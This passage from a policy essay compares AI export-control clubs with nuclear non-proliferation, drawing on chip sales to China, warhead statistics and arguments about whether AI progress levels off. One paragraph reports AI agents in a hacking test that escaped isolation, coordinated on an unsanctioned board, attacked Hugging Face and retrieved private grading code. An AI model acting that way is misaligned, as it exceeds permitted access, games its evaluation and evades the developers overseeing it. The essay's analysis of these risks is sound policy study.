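| Australia Group, since 1985 | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | Consensus on lists; each state licenses | Prior consultation on refused sales; effect hard to measure |

Quantitative studies of the groups themselves are scarce, partly because a refused sale leaves little record. Research on nuclear exports gives some idea of which members are likely to break the rules. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) examines cases from 1951 to 2000 in which states helped others with bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. It finds that such help was more likely when supplier and buyer shared an enemy, and less likely when the supplier could project military power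 over the buyer or depended on a superpower. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), which covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, finds that suppliers favour their allies and their enemies' enemies.

These findings suggest that the security payoff in the game should differ between members. China loses less than the United States when Pakistan gets nuclear technology, because a stronger Pakistan constrains India. Monitoring would not solve this problem, since China built its reactors in Pakistan openly.

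### Few members or weak rules

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, rather than by how well its members comply. States easily keep a shallow agreement, but they have more reason to cheat on a deep one, so it needs stronger enforcement. A supplier group whose members never break its rules may therefore be asking very little of them.

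Adding members tends to make an agreement shallower. Suppose three suppliers would accept controls on ten, eight and three kinds of goods. If all three write the list by consensus, it will cover only three kinds. If the two stricter ones start alone, their list can cover eight, and they can admit the third supplier once it accepts all eight. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) recommends starting with the most committed states and admitting others later, and argues that groups can achieve deeper cooperation this way.

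The Nuclear Suppliers Group had grown from seven members to 27 when it adopted stricter export conditions in 1992, so a group can add members and tighten its rules at the same time, at least after a shock like the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, included Russia from the start and dropped the veto that CoCom members had over each other's exports. Starting with a strict list of controlled items does not settle later decisions, because a supplier that joins afterwards can veto additions if the club works by consensus.

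Michael Gilligan raised a different objection in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). The trade-off depends on making every member adopt the same policy, and it can disappear if members may take on different obligations. Different obligations work well for pollution, where each country's cuts help regardless of what others do. They work less well for export controls, because a buyer can go to whichever supplier restricts the fewest items. A broad group with uneven rules may still be useful if the lenient members don't make the most important items, as with AI chips, where Kazakhstan's controls matter much less than those of the Netherlands or Taiwan.

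### American chips for China

Three years after the first controls on AI chips, President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. On the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance, the H200 scores more than three times as high as the A100, which those controls had covered.

The policy changed direction several times in 2025. In April the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it promised to grant those licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

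The H200 decision came in December 2025, after what The Information called intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government's share was now 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such chips case by case instead of normally refusing them, and limited sales to half the volume sold to American customers.

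The Commerce Department then approved the sale to China of more than 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee's announcement does not list how many chips of each type were approved. If all the approved chips were as fast as an H100, they would provide more computing power than all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

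The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Two of them said he sometimes did so over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc relates.

Far fewer chips arrived than Washington had approved. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China had its own import licensing system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

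In the third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. H200s had been piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back approvals. So for much of 2026, China was refusing chips that the United States was willing to sell.

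If all $2.4 billion came from H200s, the US government's 25% share would be $600 million for one quarter. That is a small sum for the Treasury, but it gives the country that enforces the controls a direct financial interest in exceptions to them.

### The tightening before the Shenzhen summit

American officials were also trying to close gaps in the controls. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed.

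The larger change came on 16 November, as Trump set off for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau said that such access could help train models for military and intelligence work, including weapons design and cyber-espionage. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

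The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales abroad. The department had promised a replacement for the Biden administration's global rule in early 2025. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

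Reuters also noted that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology just before meeting Chinese leaders. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, and the dispute over chips was still unresolved afterwards (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If Washington adopts a control partly to gain leverage, it may later trade it away. An ally that had adopted the same control would then have lost sales to help the United States get a deal.

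### What allies see

The Netherlands and Japan have the most reason to compare what they give up with what the United States does. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, even though the company could not sell its most advanced machines there. The Dutch government withholds those machines so that Chinese factories cannot make chips as good as Nvidia's. When the United States approves the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, an American company gets business that the Dutch export ban helped to protect.

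There is a reasonable case for the American policy. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. Selling it may take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on a supplier that can refuse the next order, whereas a lithography machine would help China make chips for years. But ASML could similarly argue that selling older machines takes customers from Chinese toolmakers and keeps Chinese factories dependent on Dutch parts and engineers. If each government accepts this argument only for its own exports, the club will soon have few common rules.

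The November rule puts another partner, Singapore, in an awkward position. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the United States named it, with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, as a country with a higher than normal risk of diverting chips to China. Singaporean companies now need licences for advanced chips, while American companies operating in Singapore are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system.

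These threats resemble the fine that A imposes on B in the game, and they may work. Singapore relies on trade with the United States and cannot easily buy comparable chips elsewhere. But no ally can impose a similar penalty on the United States for approving 879,000 chips. The Atlantic Council observed that views on China within the Trump administration range widely, and that the administration's eventual position will probably affect some allies' willingness to engage with Pax Silica. An ally can no longer veto an American licence, as it could under CoCom, but it can delay tightening its own rules. The Dutch government and parliament would have good reason to ask what the United States is giving up before they restrict ASML further.

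### A record that would count

A supplier shows restraint when its government refuses profitable sales to eager buyers. Low sales alone do not show this, because the buyer may be the one refusing. Nvidia's exports to China fell in November 2026 largely because Beijing was turning chips away. If the United States refused most export applications for two years while Chinese companies were free to import, that would be much stronger evidence of a commitment than a quarter with no shipments.

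Members could also measure undercutting by recording every refused sale and checking whether another member later approved a similar one. In a working club, Japanese companies would not sell machines that the Netherlands had refused to license, and American companies would not sell machines that either country had refused. The list of controlled goods would have to keep up with the technology, because members can easily obey a list that covers only obsolete chips.

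Allies can currently see very little of how the United States licenses exports, because the licences are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called its release of licensing figures the most detailed in the history of the export control law. A club could give its members the same figures every quarter, including who bought the chips and which objections the licensing agency overruled, so that breaches would be noticed sooner. Members would also need to punish their own companies, as Japan did after the Toshiba sale, and not just their partners' companies.

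The 90-day deadline provides an early test. By mid-February 2027, data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have licences or face future export restrictions. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so it could reject most or approve nearly all under the same rule.

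## Is it enough to limit the number of holders?

Even if every member kept its promises to refuse sales, a club would only keep the technology from newcomers. Its members could still improve the technology as fast as they liked. How much safety a club provides therefore depends on whether the danger comes mainly from newcomers or from the members' own work.

Call the yearly danger from spread $P$ and the yearly danger from the members' own work $D$. A club that stops a share $b$ of the spread removes $bP$. It may also change $D$ by some amount $\Delta D$, because members might race harder, or less hard, once they have shut others out. The club makes the world safer only if

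$bP > \Delta D$

Suppose, with invented figures, that $P$ is 8 and $D$ is 2. A club that stops three quarters of the spread cuts $P$ to 2 and the total from 10 to 4. If $P$ is 2 and $D$ is 8, the same club cuts the total only to 8.5. If racing among its members also raises $D$ by a fifth, the total is 10.1, slightly worse than with no club.

### When further advance stops paying

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation is enough if the incentive to take dangerous risks falls as the technology improves, but not if it stays high. In their account, it fell for nuclear weapons. Once each superpower had a secure second strike, meaning it could absorb an attack and still strike back, one more warhead was worth little. The superpowers could then agree to limit their deployed warheads in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START). The NPT supported those limits, because more nuclear-armed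 states would have given both sides more threats to counter.

Pentagon estimates from the 1960s show how quickly the returns from adding warheads fell. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked at the Pentagon under McNamara, published them in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). If 400 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 30% of its people and destroy 76% of its industry. Eight hundred would kill 39% and destroy 77%.

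### The superpowers' arsenals under the treaty

By most accounts both superpowers could strike back by about 1970, but together they kept adding warheads until 1986.

| Warheads, without most retired ones | 1968 | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,561 | 23,317 | about 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | about 9,400 | about 40,700 | about 4,400 |
| Together | about 39,000 | about 64,000 | about 8,100 |

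The first two American figures are official and come from the 2024 and 2021 editions of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are outside estimates. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reproduces a table by two American analysts, gives 45,000 for 1986. That total apparently includes retired weapons; Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) puts their number at 4,277. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), which they keep up to date.

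The total number of American warheads fell by a fifth between 1968 and 1986, but the number of strategic warheads, the long-range ones meant for the other superpower's homeland, grew. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* shows an increase from about 8,000 in the 1960s to 14,481 in 1986, while the United States scrapped shorter-range weapons. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) shows a sixfold rise in Soviet strategic warheads, from 1,713 in 1968 to 10,212 in 1986. Much of this growth came from putting several warheads on one missile. The United States deployed a land-based missile with up to three warheads from 1970 and a submarine missile with up to ten from 1971.

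The superpowers probably still had a substantial incentive to race after each could strike back. One reason they went on is that further warheads, though they added little to the ability to retaliate, could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. At full strength the Soviet Union had 308 of its largest missiles, the SS-18. With ten warheads on each, it could have aimed three at every one of America's 1,000 Minuteman silos. American submarines would still have survived to retaliate, but military planners on both sides did not want to rely on one kind of weapon.

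The reductions came much later. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit arms control agreements for them, but that the overwhelming majority of the decline took place in the 1990s. The START treaties limited deployed strategic weapons but did not require anyone to destroy warheads. The United States withdrew most of its short-range weapons after President George H. W. Bush announced the step in September 1991, without waiting for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could have made such cuts safely 20 years earlier. Article VI had obliged them to negotiate throughout that time, but they made the deepest cuts only when the Cold War was ending.

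The levelling-off claim can still be read in a weaker sense, that once both sides can retaliate, falling behind is no longer fatal, so neither has to gamble to catch up and both can stop when relations improve. That is a considerable benefit, but the arsenals remain dangerous in the meantime. Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States had about 7,250 strategic weapons on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to believe it. Keeping the bomb from other countries did not reduce the danger of a false alarm between these two.

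### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia has said it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does, but Washington never formally answered.

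If the reward for more weapons has levelled off, the United States and Russia should show some restraint without a treaty. So far they seem to be within the old limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) gives the last figures they exchanged, from September 2022, as 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, and estimates that China has about 492. But a military could load more warheads onto its existing missiles without exceeding the limit of 700.

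China is a harder case because its arsenal is still growing. It has about 620 warheads, and Lewis expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, with no clear endpoint. China may be reaching the same plateau later, since it wants to be sure its own weapons would survive an attack. But American planners who have to deter Russia and China together may conclude that a force sized for Russia alone is too small, and Russia may then respond to an American buildup. The NPT sets no ceiling on China's arsenal. The number of warheads available for use worldwide already rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

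Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Lewis proposes that each country simply pledge to stay at or below 700 missiles and bombers as long as the others do the same. Satellites could check this without inspectors, and nobody would have to dismantle anything. Such a pledge is easiest to keep if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that each additional weapon is worth less than the last.

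### Whether AI levels off

An AI model, unlike a warhead, can help to build its successor. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If so, a developer that gets ahead with a better model can also build the next one faster.

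That is evidence against levelling off, but it is not conclusive. METR measured how fast one company progressed, whereas the condition is about how much each further step is worth. The two can differ, as they did in the 1970s, when the superpowers added warheads quickly although each one was worth less than the last.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe one way that AI might level off. Developers could learn to make a certain class of systems reliably do what they intend. They would then have little reason to build riskier systems for a modest gain in capability, and a non-proliferation club might be enough. But if the riskier systems were far more capable, a government that feared its rival would still be tempted to build them. Companies would be tempted too, because a better model, unlike a warhead, can be sold to millions of customers.

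Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose mutual threats of sabotage, which might impose a limit that the technology itself lacks, as long as rivals could detect a dangerous project in time.

If the temptation never declines, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the world eventually to "draw the black ball from the urn", an image for an invention that ends in disaster. Suppose each developer runs a 2% chance of disaster every year, independently of the others. With two developers, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 years is

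$1 - 0.98^{2 \times 20} \approx 55\%$

With ten developers it is 98%. Having fewer developers helps a great deal in this example, but nobody would call the result safe.

### Danger inside the leading states and danger from spread

Limiting the number of states that hold a technology does not limit how many people work on it inside those states. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to find 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in a few hours, including the nerve agent VX. The company was in a leading state, so denying technology to foreigners would not have affected it.

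The most serious case in 2026 came from a leading developer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. An export control could not have stopped this, because no outsider had to obtain anything, but safer testing or limits on development might have.

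Attacks by criminals are evidence for the other side. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026 (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI. The timing of the rise also fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights by mid-September, but timing alone cannot show which models the attackers used.

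The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Spread is therefore doing more visible harm now, but organisations can defend themselves against much of it. That is harder to say of agents that escape their developer's control, especially if later agents are more capable.

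| Danger | Where it arises | What a club could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and attack other systems | A leading developer | Keep the number of such developers small |
| Developers skip precautions to stay ahead | Competition among members | Little, unless members also limit their own work |
| Criminals use open-weight models | Spread | Stop the release of dangerous models, but not recall them |
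| Criminals buy resold access to closed models | Spread from a member's own companies | Require companies to check their users |
| A member uses AI against others | A leading state | Agree on norms of use |

The table suggests why NPT+ adds norms of use to non-proliferation. The incident channel and the understanding on human control that the United States and China reached in 2026 address dangers among the holders. Equal limits on development would go further. But rules for leading states and companies cannot protect a hospital from a criminal who has already downloaded a model, so neither kind of policy can replace the other.

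### Fewer rivals, higher stakes

Keeping the club small may also reduce the danger inside it. Ten developers form 45 pairs that might distrust each other, while two form only one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that members of a small club can learn more about one another through espionage and maintain norms more easily. Promising outsiders a share of the benefits may also persuade some of them to drop out of the race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, adding teams can make disaster more likely.

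But in their model, teams may also take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its safety tests, and might be more careful if it could not see the rival. Better information therefore helps members enforce an agreement, but it could make the race more dangerous if there is no agreement.

The nuclear record partly supports the fear that a privileged few will race harder. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the world has built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that the two superpowers built about 97% of them. Britain and France kept a few hundred each. However, the American stockpile peaked in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty did not start the race. The superpowers raced because of their rivalry, and the treaty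 left them free to continue.

An AI club could worsen its members' rivalry if they thought the winner would dominate everyone else. Controls that only partly deny a rival the technology carry a similar danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with less computing power but serious security fears may be less willing to spend time and money on precautions (the "safety tax"). If chip controls slow China without stopping it, Chinese developers might skip tests to catch up.

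### Evidence that would favour each view

METR could repeat its estimate at several companies. A return to the pace of 2024 and 2025 would be a mild sign of levelling off. The evidence would be stronger if a developer kept using a safer system rather than adopt a riskier, more capable one, and lost few customers or contracts as a result. If each new model instead gave its owner a larger advantage than the last, non-proliferation alone would look increasingly inadequate.

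Researchers could study whether fewer rivals race less by measuring how long developers test their models before release, and whether that changes when a competitor drops out. Suppose Chinese companies fell two years behind. If American companies then tested for longer, that would support the hope that a small club is safer, whereas cutting their tests to beat one another would support the fear that a few companies will race harder for a larger prize.

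Governments could also record which model was involved in each serious AI incident and how the people responsible obtained it. The channel between Washington and Beijing could supply some of this information. The record should include the damage done, because hundreds of thefts by criminals using free models may cause less harm than one failure at a leading company.
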